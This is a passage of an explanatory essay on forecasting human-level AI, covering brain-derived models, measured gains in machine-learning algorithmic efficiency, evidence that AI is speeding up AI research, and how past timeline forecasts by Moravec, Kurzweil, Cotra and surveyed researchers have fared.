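Kurzweil's argument depends on better brain maps leading to better algorithms, which hasn't happened so far. The ideas that AI clearly took from the brain date from the 1940s to the 1960s, when neuroscientists had crude instruments and recorded from a few cells at a time. Brain mapping has improved greatly since then, but none of the methods behind today's leading AI systems came from a connectome.

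### Predicting a brain and understanding it

Neuroscientists have recently borrowed the method behind language models, training a large network on brain recordings and testing whether it can predict new ones. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes a "digital twin" of a mouse's visual cortex, which a Stanford team trained on the brain activity of mice watching action movies. The twin can predict how the neurons will respond to images the mice have never seen. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams, including ones at Meta and Neuralink, are investing tens of millions of dollars in such models.

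In November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton, who helped make the "digital sphinx," and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also explain it. A model can predict something without explaining it. Sailors used tide tables for centuries before Newton explained the tides, and although the tables were useful, no one could have learned about gravity from them.

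Some theories both predict and explain. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described a neuron's electrical pulse with four variables. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* points out that their equations predicted the shape of the pulse and explained it by sodium rushing into the cell and potassium flowing out more slowly. A network with millions of weights may predict better without providing an explanation short enough for people to reason with.

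A model may also predict brain activity for the wrong reason. Long written words usually take longer to say, so a model trained only on text can predict some of the activity in a listener's hearing areas from word length.

Prediction can still be a step toward understanding. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, grants that AI models that mimic brain activity weren't built to explain the brain. She thinks scientists can still learn from them by treating them as model organisms, altering them and seeing what happens, as biologists do with flies and mice. Researchers can run thousands of experiments on a digital twin in an afternoon, switch off any part of it, and then test the most interesting results in a few real mice. That helps only if they can work out what the model is doing. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, is hopeful about these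 models, but she and a colleague think scientists need to understand the models' inner mechanisms better first, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (2026). Machine learning researchers are developing methods for this, and The Transmitter's *Trading places* notes that they have taken up explanation just as many neuroscientists have turned to prediction.

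Rising prediction scores are therefore weak evidence that neuroscientists are identifying the brain's algorithms. A perfect model of a mouse's visual cortex would predict how neurons there respond when the mouse watches a movie, but to build something smarter from it, an engineer would still have to find out how the mouse learned to see.

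## Measured progress in machine learning algorithms

Engineers found most of the methods behind today's AI systems without much help from brain research, so a forecast based on better algorithms depends mainly on continued progress in machine learning. That progress is easier to measure than progress in understanding the brain. Nearly every study finds that engineers need much less computation each year to reach the same performance. The studies differ on how much less, and on whether the savings come from new ideas or from running a few old ideas on bigger computers.

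### Counting the computation saved

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers choose a level of performance and track how much computation it takes to train a program to that level. If a method from 2020 takes 100 units of computation and one from 2022 takes 25, algorithms have become four times as efficient. Researchers usually count arithmetic operations instead of hours or dollars, so that faster or cheaper chips don't affect the result.

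Forecasters combine this gain with the growth in computing by calculating effective compute:

effective compute = computation used × efficiency gain since a reference date

If the computation needed for a task halves every eight months, it halves three times in two years, an eightfold gain. A company that trained a network with the same amount of computation as two years earlier would match what the old methods could achieve with eight times as much. If it also uses more computation, the two gains multiply. The computation used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, or 16.8-fold in two years, so effective compute would grow about 134-fold (8 × 16.8) in that time.

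A forecaster who looks only at hardware can therefore badly underestimate progress. But the formula assumes that a better method reduces the computation needed by the same factor for small networks as for huge ones, which is doubtful.

### From image recognition to language

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much computation later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test photographs. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks from published code and counted the operations each one needed to reach that score. By 2019 the most efficient network needed a 44th of the computation AlexNet had used, which means the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law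 would have improved hardware 11-fold over the same seven years.

The figure depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training photographs, and if its makers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Efficiency improved at different rates on other tasks. A transformer from 2017 matched a 2014 translation system with 1/61 of the computation, so the computation needed halved about every six months.

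For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, relied mostly on published results. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with scores for how well they predicted the next word in standard collections of text, such as Wikipedia articles. They began with a formula that other researchers had found to describe such scores:

error = A/N^α + B/D^β

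Here N is the number of weights in the network, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then raise the effective values of N and D, each by a fixed percentage a year, as if every network and every collection of text had grown. The growth rates that best fit the 231 models give the speed of algorithmic progress.

The computation needed halved about every eight months, with an estimated 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to a gain of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year. At the central rate, the gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about 22,000-fold. The computation used in training grew about a million-fold in the same period, so effective compute grew roughly 22 billion-fold.

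Ho and colleagues warned against taking the 22,000 figure literally, because no comparison in their data showed a saving even half that large. Newer models also tended to be bigger, which made it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better methods. Ho and colleagues' formula also assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill later argued that correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times lower.

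### Estimates since 2025

Later estimates are mostly higher but no more precise. In February 2026, Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, reviewed the published estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Including their error bars, they ranged from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

These estimates vary partly because researchers measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a single scale to compare models that never took the same test. Its main method gives a sixfold gain each year, while alternative methods give tenfold or twentyfold gains. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the cost of running a model rather than training one. It finds that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after accounting for competition and cheaper hardware. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress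 Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers only the models that reached a given score with the least computation so far, and finds that the computation needed halves every two months.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training for image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | not given |
| Ho and colleagues | Training to predict text, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
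| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models | 3× | not given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training, many tests on one scale | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | Training to match an existing score | 60× | not given |
| Anson Ho's best guess, 2026 | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that three figures give similar halving times, of six to eight months. But one is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and another is the estimate from the price of running models, so they only weakly confirm one another.

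The shortage of data is a bigger problem. Companies rarely publish how much computation they used, and an estimate may rest on a few models. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and matched its performance with roughly a fifth of the computation. Treating those two models as a trend would imply an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

The highest figures also measure progress in matching abilities that other models already have, which is easier than achieving them first. A company can train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's performance and took 3% as much computation to train, not counting the computation used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the computation needed to reproduce an existing ability, but it gives little help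 in developing an ability that no model has yet. Some studies that try to leave out distilled models still find very fast progress, so distillation can't fully explain the highest figures.

Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could produce a tenfold gain each year. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model should be about a million times as efficient, yet their designs are fairly similar. He thinks much of the difference comes from better training data, because companies now filter their text carefully, generate some of it with other models, and spend billions of dollars on data. If he is right, part of what is called algorithmic progress is improvement in training data.

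### Two changes that pay off at large scale

The other explanation is that a few inventions save more computation the more of it a company uses. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by trying to identify the inventions that produced the 22,000-fold gain.

Researchers started with a small modern transformer, replaced its parts one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most parts reduced the computation by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate reductions, including the one from the transformer itself, gave a factor of 21.7, but testing all the changes together gave only 7.9. The inventions partly do the same job, so having one reduces the benefit of another. Adding generous estimates from other researchers for better data and untested changes raised the total to about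 76, which is almost 300 times smaller than the gain to be explained.

The team then trained networks of different sizes to see whether the savings changed with scale. An LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that was standard for language before 2017, needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By contrast, replacing a transformer's newer parts with older ones raised the computation needed by about the same factor at every size.

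The second change that depends on scale was a correction to how developers divide computation between network size and training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised companies with more computation to use most of it for bigger networks. With a hundred times the computation, a company following this advice would make its network about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, the DeepMind team that built the Chinchilla model found that size and text should grow about equally, by roughly tenfold each in this case. Following the earlier advice wastes little computation in small networks but increasingly more in large ones.

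Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the amount of computation a notable model used in 2023. Counting each saving in doublings rather than as a factor makes the shares easy to compare, because doublings can be added.

| Change | Saving at 2023 scale | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× | 8.5 |
| Better balance of network size and text | 3.7× | 1.9 |
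| All other changes included | 2.6× | 1.4 |
| Total | 3,360× | 11.7 |

Two changes account for 10.4 of the 11.7 doublings, or 88%. The total gain is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's estimate of 22,000-fold. Better data, inventions that the team didn't test, or errors in either estimate could explain the difference.

The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. The team ran its final experiments on eight processors in three days, and the LSTMs used less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation of a notable 2023 model. When the team made the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, and making the same change another way gave a range of 17 to more than two million. Researchers have also spent much less time learning how to scale up LSTMs than transformers, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the team's. But the two changes produced most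 of the measured gain in all these calculations, so the finding that a few changes dominate is much firmer than the total.

Gundlach has since used a different kind of evidence, a speedrun in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible and publish each improvement. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, he estimates progress at about 1.6-fold a year when the data and network size stay fixed. This is close to what the earlier experiments found for networks of a fixed size, and far below the tenfold that Ho guessed for all training at the largest scale.

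### Why hardware and algorithms are not separate trends

If a method saves more computation at larger scales, a company can make "algorithmic progress" by scaling up, without inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers that all have the same design, including one recent improvement, and use more computation every year. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over transformers without the improvement stays at a factor of two. The same models therefore show exponential progress or none, depending on which older method a researcher compares them with.

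The team estimates that at small scales, algorithms improved only about 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives for hardware. The largest gains went to companies that were also spending far more on computation. Faster hardware and better algorithms therefore partly overlap as reasons to expect human-level AI soon, and treating them as independent counts some of the growth in computing twice.

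The part of algorithmic progress that comes from scale would stop if computation stopped growing. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year and half of that gain, counted in doublings, comes from scale (the half is an invented figure). With computation growing 4.1-fold a year, effective compute grows about 12-fold. If companies stopped increasing the computation they use, growth would fall to about 1.7-fold a year, because half of the algorithmic gain would disappear too. A forecaster who treated the two trends as separate would expect it to fall only to threefold.

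New methods may also become harder to find. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." An idea can also work only in a large network, and researchers who can't afford a large test will miss it.

But progress wouldn't necessarily stop. Ho notes that AI systems improved in the year before his review without much growth in the computation used to train them. Better data seems a more likely cause than any effect of scale, and companies can keep improving data on a fixed budget.

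### Cheaper at old tasks or able to do new ones

All these studies measure how much computing power it takes to reach a level of performance that some machine has already reached. They show that this amount is falling for known tasks. But as Yudkowsky objected, nobody knows how much computing power human-level AI would take. The studies don't provide that figure, and they can't show whether an important ability is still missing.

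Efficiency studies cannot show how much effective compute human-level AI would need, so forecasts built on effective compute have to assume an amount. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could automate the economy, calculates how fast effective compute will grow and converts effective compute into the share of work that machines can do. Users choose how much effective compute would automate everything, which sets the distance to human level. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and ignores differences between scales.

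The objection can go too far, though, because methods that reduced the computation needed for old tasks have often made new ones possible. Hernandez and Brown argued that their 44-fold gain probably missed the larger part of progress. They could measure savings only after AlexNet existed, but AlexNet was itself a great advance. Earlier programs might have needed an enormous amount of computation to match it. Similarly, they noted that scaling up a 2013 Go program to the level of AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional, could easily have taken a thousand times as much computation. Nobody would have paid for that, so in practice the better algorithm created the ability.

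More recently, companies have used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Ho and a colleague estimated that on some science and mathematics tests, the first reasoning models gained as much as they would have from about ten times more computation in ordinary training, but these models also use more computation each time they answer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index of many tests rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, roughly when these methods spread. Progress on a separate measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sped up by 40% later that year.

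Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* checked four measures and found no acceleration in one of them, which tests whether models can write working code within five attempts and without outside tools. Companies had not focused their training on such conditions. This fits the worry that AI improves fastest where engineers have a good test to train for, and that a combined index can hide what AI still can't do.

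Forecasters have good reason to expect more efficient methods to bring new abilities, as such methods did in Go and mathematics. But the efficiency trend doesn't show which abilities will come next, or how much computation the last ones needed for human-level AI will require.

### Whether AI is speeding up the research

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns predicts that better AI will help engineers improve AI faster. METR's *February 2026 progress report* covers the first careful trials, in which the models of early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. Later models seemed to speed them up. Since then, AI has taken over much of the programming at the leading companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, people working on OpenAI's coding tool Codex finished a very large piece of work on about 8% of working days in spring 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

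Faster programming speeds up research by a smaller factor, because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. If programming takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project still takes 55% as long as before. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written before the latest evidence, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast.

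In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One new model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computation and organizational investment.

A few weeks later, METR published much stronger evidence in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's test results, computing, staffing and use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main calculation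 as 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain this. METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

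If the doubling is real, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If computation and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress per year, doubling the total means four units, and algorithms have to supply three of them if computation still supplies one. Cotra assumes that the pace of algorithm research is proportional to the square root of labor and to the square root of the computation available for experiments, so tripling the pace with the same computation takes nine times the labor.

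Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates a gain of four to nine times. She raises this to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. That is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report, but the agreement isn't strong support, since people are poor judges of their own productivity. The calculation also treats computation and algorithms as separate factors, which Gundlach's results put in doubt.

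The reports from Google DeepMind and METR don't necessarily conflict, since they concern different companies. *My picture of the present in AI* had already included a guess that Google DeepMind's researchers gained less from AI because its models were worse at programming. Google DeepMind's account has also changed. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. METR had far more access to Anthropic than outsiders usually get, so its finding deserves more weight than a company's description of itself. The finding is good evidence that AI has begun to speed up this research in at least one company, but much weaker evidence for a speedup by a factor of two.

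It is harder to judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. But in METR's earlier tests, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, AI agents often beat people at small tasks with low budgets and fell behind as the tasks got harder and the budgets grew. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that even millions of automated researchers could run into limits, because somebody has to divide the work among them and combine the results. And if the most valuable ideas can only be recognized in very large networks, those researchers would have to wait for large experiments just as people do. They might avoid this by finding better training data or methods that save computation at every scale, but nobody has yet tested how far that could go.

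## How past forecasts turned out and what forecasters now expect

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since at least the 1960s, and some of those dates have passed. Forecasts based on hardware project a trend in computing power and conclude that human-level AI will arrive when the trend reaches a certain point. Moravec was right about the trend but wrong that human-level AI would arrive at the point he chose. Kurzweil's trends are behind schedule, though his conclusion about human-level AI could still come true.

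### Dates based on hardware and brain models

The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about an "ultraintelligent machine," one that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. In 1970 he expected such a machine in about 1993, but by then nobody had built even a machine of human ability. Good's record is weak evidence for or against arguments from measured trends. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, list an earlier forecast of his, from 1962, among those based simply on the forecaster's feelings.

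Moravec's forecasts provide a much better test. In 1988 he expected that by about 2010 supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain, 10 trillion operations per second, and that human-level AI would arrive at about the same time. Yudkowsky says computers reached that speed in 2008, but Japan's Earth Simulator, which few laboratories could have afforded, had passed it by 2002. The hardware was on time or early, but human-level AI had not arrived by 2010. Moravec's later forecast of what $1,000 would buy by 2030 also came true early, at least for low-precision arithmetic. He was right about the hardware but wrongly assumed that the programs would be ready at the same time.

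In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), Kurzweil said that by 2029, now three years away, computers would match and then quickly exceed people in the areas where people were still superior. This is a stricter target than passing a conversation test. His predictions for the years before 2029 have turned out worse than Moravec's. Supercomputers reached his figure for the brain, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, in about 2013 instead of 2010. He expected personal computers to reach it by around 2020, but at the end of 2025, $1,000 bought AI chips with about a hundredth of that power. The complete brain maps he expected this decade are even further behind. If human-level AI does arrive by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date but largely wrong about how it would happen.

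In a 2015 paper, Eliasmith gave a timetable estimating how many neurons ordinary and neuromorphic computers would be able to simulate in real time, and which perceptual, motor and cognitive skills would be possible at each stage. He assumed that capacity would double every 18 months, or grow about tenfold every five years. At that rate, a million simulated neurons in 2015 would become 100 billion by 2040, roughly as many as in a human brain. He warned that real neurons are more sophisticated than simulated ones.

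The neuron counts in Eliasmith's forecast look achievable. Intel's Hala Point, a neuromorphic computer from 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, whereas a million in 2015 growing at Eliasmith's rate would have reached only about 63 million by 2024. But the number of simulated neurons has been a poor predictor of behavior. Language models write programs and prove theorems without simulating biological neurons. They also run on conventional chips, whereas Eliasmith thought neuromorphic hardware would most likely become the standard for artificial agents. His fifty-year forecast runs until about 2065, so it remains open.

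### The skeptics' dates

Skeptics have given dates too, and none of those dates has passed. When Allen and Greaves doubted in 2011 that the singularity would come by 2045, they meant something beyond human-level AI. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) defines the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself to become more intelligent and its intelligence begins to grow exponentially. Human-level AI in 2030 would therefore not prove them wrong about the singularity, but it would refute Allen's related doubt that anyone could build an equivalent of the brain from scratch by 2045.

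Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, is skeptical of runaway growth in AI. But like many of his colleagues, he expected in 2016 that AI would be superhuman in "just 30 or 40 years," or between 2046 and 2056. He argued that a system that learns to do a task better doesn't thereby learn to improve its own learning method. At the time, people had made every improvement to deep learning themselves. This argument is weaker now that METR has found AI speeding up research at Anthropic. His argument from diminishing returns has held up better. If the first generation of AI improves by one half and each later one improves by half as much as the one before, the gains (½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on) never add up to more than 1, so the system never becomes more than twice as intelligent as it was at the start. Nobody knows yet whether improvements in AI will shrink like this.

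Other skeptics interviewed by IEEE Spectrum in 2017 expected a much longer wait. The psychologist Gary Marcus thought it could take 20 to 50 years for machines to read, and to reason about new situations, as fluently as people. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected robots recognizably as intelligent and conscious as humans to take well over a hundred years. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book about brain emulations, thought computers would match the brain within about a century if people managed to emulate brains, and in two to four centuries if they didn't. He was unusual in expecting emulation to be the faster route. That now looks like a mistake, because trained networks have advanced much further than emulations in the decade since.

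| Forecaster | What they expected | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1970 | A machine far more intelligent than any person | About 1993 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level AI | About 2010 | Wrong |
| Allen and Greaves, 2011 | No singularity | Before 2045 | Open |
| Eliasmith, 2015 | Human-level minds and bodies | About 2065 | Open |
| Walsh, 2016 | Superhuman AI | 2046–2056 | Open |
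| Kurzweil, 2017 | Computers at least equal to people in every area | By 2029 | Open |
| Marcus, 2017 | Reading and reasoning as fluently as people | 2037–2067 | Open, but may prove too late |
| Hanson, 2017 | Computers as capable as the brain | By about 2117 with emulation, 2217–2417 without | Open |
| Brooks, 2017 | Robots as intelligent and conscious as people | After 2117 | Open |

The table makes the optimists look worse than they deserve. Until human-level AI exists, every forecast whose date has passed must be wrong, however good the reasoning was, while a forecast that it will take a century can't yet have failed. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, the comparison will reverse, because Marcus, Hanson and Brooks will all be wrong. The failures of Good and Moravec also aren't fully independent evidence, since both follow from the fact that nobody had built such a machine by 2010.

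### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra tried to fix the main weakness of Moravec's method. She estimated the computation needed to train a powerful AI system, while Moravec had estimated the computation needed to run one. She also used a wide range of estimates instead of a single number. She was forecasting transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A program that could do most remote jobs would probably qualify.

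The model, usually called biological anchors, begins with an estimate of how much computation the training would need with 2020 methods. Cotra based several estimates on biology and weighted them by how plausible she found them.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from examples lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
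| Medium horizon | The examples last from about 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The examples last from 12 days to 32 years | 15% |
| Genome | The network has about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal nervous systems have performed | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all these estimates were too low.

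The lifetime figure uses Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, which comes to 10^24 operations over a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The evolution figure is around 10^41. Colossus 2, the largest data center, could in theory perform 10^24 low-precision operations in about eight minutes, but 10^41 would take it more than a trillion years.

Most of the weight is on the three horizon anchors, which use the formula

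training computation = computation per second × number of examples × seconds per example.

Training takes more computation when a network has to run longer before its performance can be measured. A guess about the next word can be scored immediately, but the results of a decision about how to run a company may not be clear for months. If each example lasts an hour instead of a second, training takes 3,600 times as much computation.

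Cotra then estimated when somebody could afford the training:

1. Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years.
2. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years.
3. The largest project spends $1 billion on training by 2025. Spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of US economic output.
4. Training becomes affordable in the first year when spending, multiplied by the computation each dollar buys, is at least as large as the computation needed.

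Under these assumptions, the largest project's effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year after 2025, so a compute requirement a thousand times larger delays the date by seven to eight years. Cotra combined the anchors and got an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

Cotra replaced the fixed requirement R in Yudkowsky's objection with a probability distribution and let the requirement fall over time. This was an improvement, since her model doesn't assume that AI arrives as soon as a computer matches the brain. Yudkowsky still thought that anchoring the requirement to biology was the same mistake, and his imagined conversation with Moravec was partly an attack on her report. The weights are also a matter of judgment, and moving most of the weight from the long horizons to the short ones would give a much earlier date from the same data.

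In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. One reason was that AI might set off very fast progress by automating only AI research, rather than a wide range of jobs. She had also come to think that training on short tasks might be enough.

The model's largest visible error is its assumption about how fast algorithms improve, which doesn't depend on biology. In the middle of Cotra's range, the computation needed halves every two and a half years, so algorithms improve 16-fold in a decade. Ho and colleagues later measured a halving every eight months for language models, a rate at which algorithms would improve about 33,000-fold in a decade. That rate may exaggerate the gain, since much of the gain appears only when companies use more computation. Cotra knew of Hernandez and Brown's 16-month figure for image recognition, but chose a slower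 rate because researchers had been working directly on that task and nobody could yet work directly on transformative AI. That was reasonable in 2020. The price of computation has also fallen somewhat faster than she assumed.

Nobody has yet tested the biological part of the model. If human-level AI arrives in the next few years, the long-horizon and evolution anchors will have been much too high. Cotra's own 2026 analysis of how fast AI is speeding up research starts from METR's measurements and uses no estimate of the brain.

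### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala made the best-known study of such forecasts. They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. Forecasts 50 years apart were common.

Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular jokes about AI predictions. The first is that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. It doesn't hold up, because of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second joke, that AI is always about 20 years away, held up better. Of the 62 forecasts they classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The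 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than amateurs.

That conclusion was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had instead used a column that recorded how each prediction was made, which marked those that relied on "expert authority" rather than on a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and Brooks therefore appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

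Armstrong then divided the forecasters by field. Among researchers working specifically on general AI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The clustering remained, but mostly among people who had chosen to work on or write about general AI, and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse."

Grace's group also cleaned up the collection by removing duplicates, surveys and predictions that weren't about general AI, and adding some that were missing. This left 65 predictions, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Those made before and after 2000 put human-level AI a similar number of years away. This suggests that the expected date has tended to move later as time passed, although most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another. The six made before 1980 were unusually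 optimistic. All six gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance with probability (½)^6, or about 1.6%.

Someone who expects human-level AI soon has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects nothing for a century. In a rough comparison, AI Impacts found that public predictions gave dates around a decade earlier than surveys of similar people did. Published forecasts therefore show what enthusiasts tended to say, and we can't use them to judge how often a careful forecast based on a good trend comes true. Only a handful of the predictions had a detailed model behind them, and most of those haven't yet been proved right or wrong.

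Armstrong and Sotala argue on theoretical grounds, independent of the spreadsheet, that people become good at judgments they can make repeatedly and check quickly, such as weather forecasts. Nobody gets that kind of practice at forecasting a machine that has never existed. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish steady work from insight. A project manager can often predict how long steady work will take, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, which has been open since 1859. They criticize forecasts of the type "Moore's law hence AI" for assuming, usually without argument, that only steady work remains.

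### What AI researchers say in surveys

Surveys avoid some of this selection because researchers don't have to write a book to be included. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. That was 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND that language models mostly drafted under human direction.

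The survey also asked some researchers when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for tasks. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that the question about occupations requires machines to be deployed as well as capable. But the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap therefore mostly shows that researchers don't have a settled view. Even with the same definition, changing how the question is asked moves the answer by 10 to 15 years.

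Other surveys have had trouble with wording. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters. It asked the experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability that the scenario would happen, and changed the text after critics pointed out the difference.

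In December 2024, a newer survey reached more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that their median estimate was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, which its AI agents had found.

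Researchers have also sometimes been too optimistic. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded 32 milestones from an earlier survey of researchers. Their median forecasts were that machines would handle telephone banking as well as a person by 2022 and translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2023. The grader counted neither as achieved, but he admitted that such grading is subjective, since banks and translators were already using AI by then.

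### Recent forecasts have mostly been too slow

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared forecasts from 2025 and early 2026 with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, who had done best at predicting political events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

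Todd reports that he underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI systems would be able to complete programming tasks that take a person three hours with 80% reliability, but they could already do so by April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. But most people correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now.

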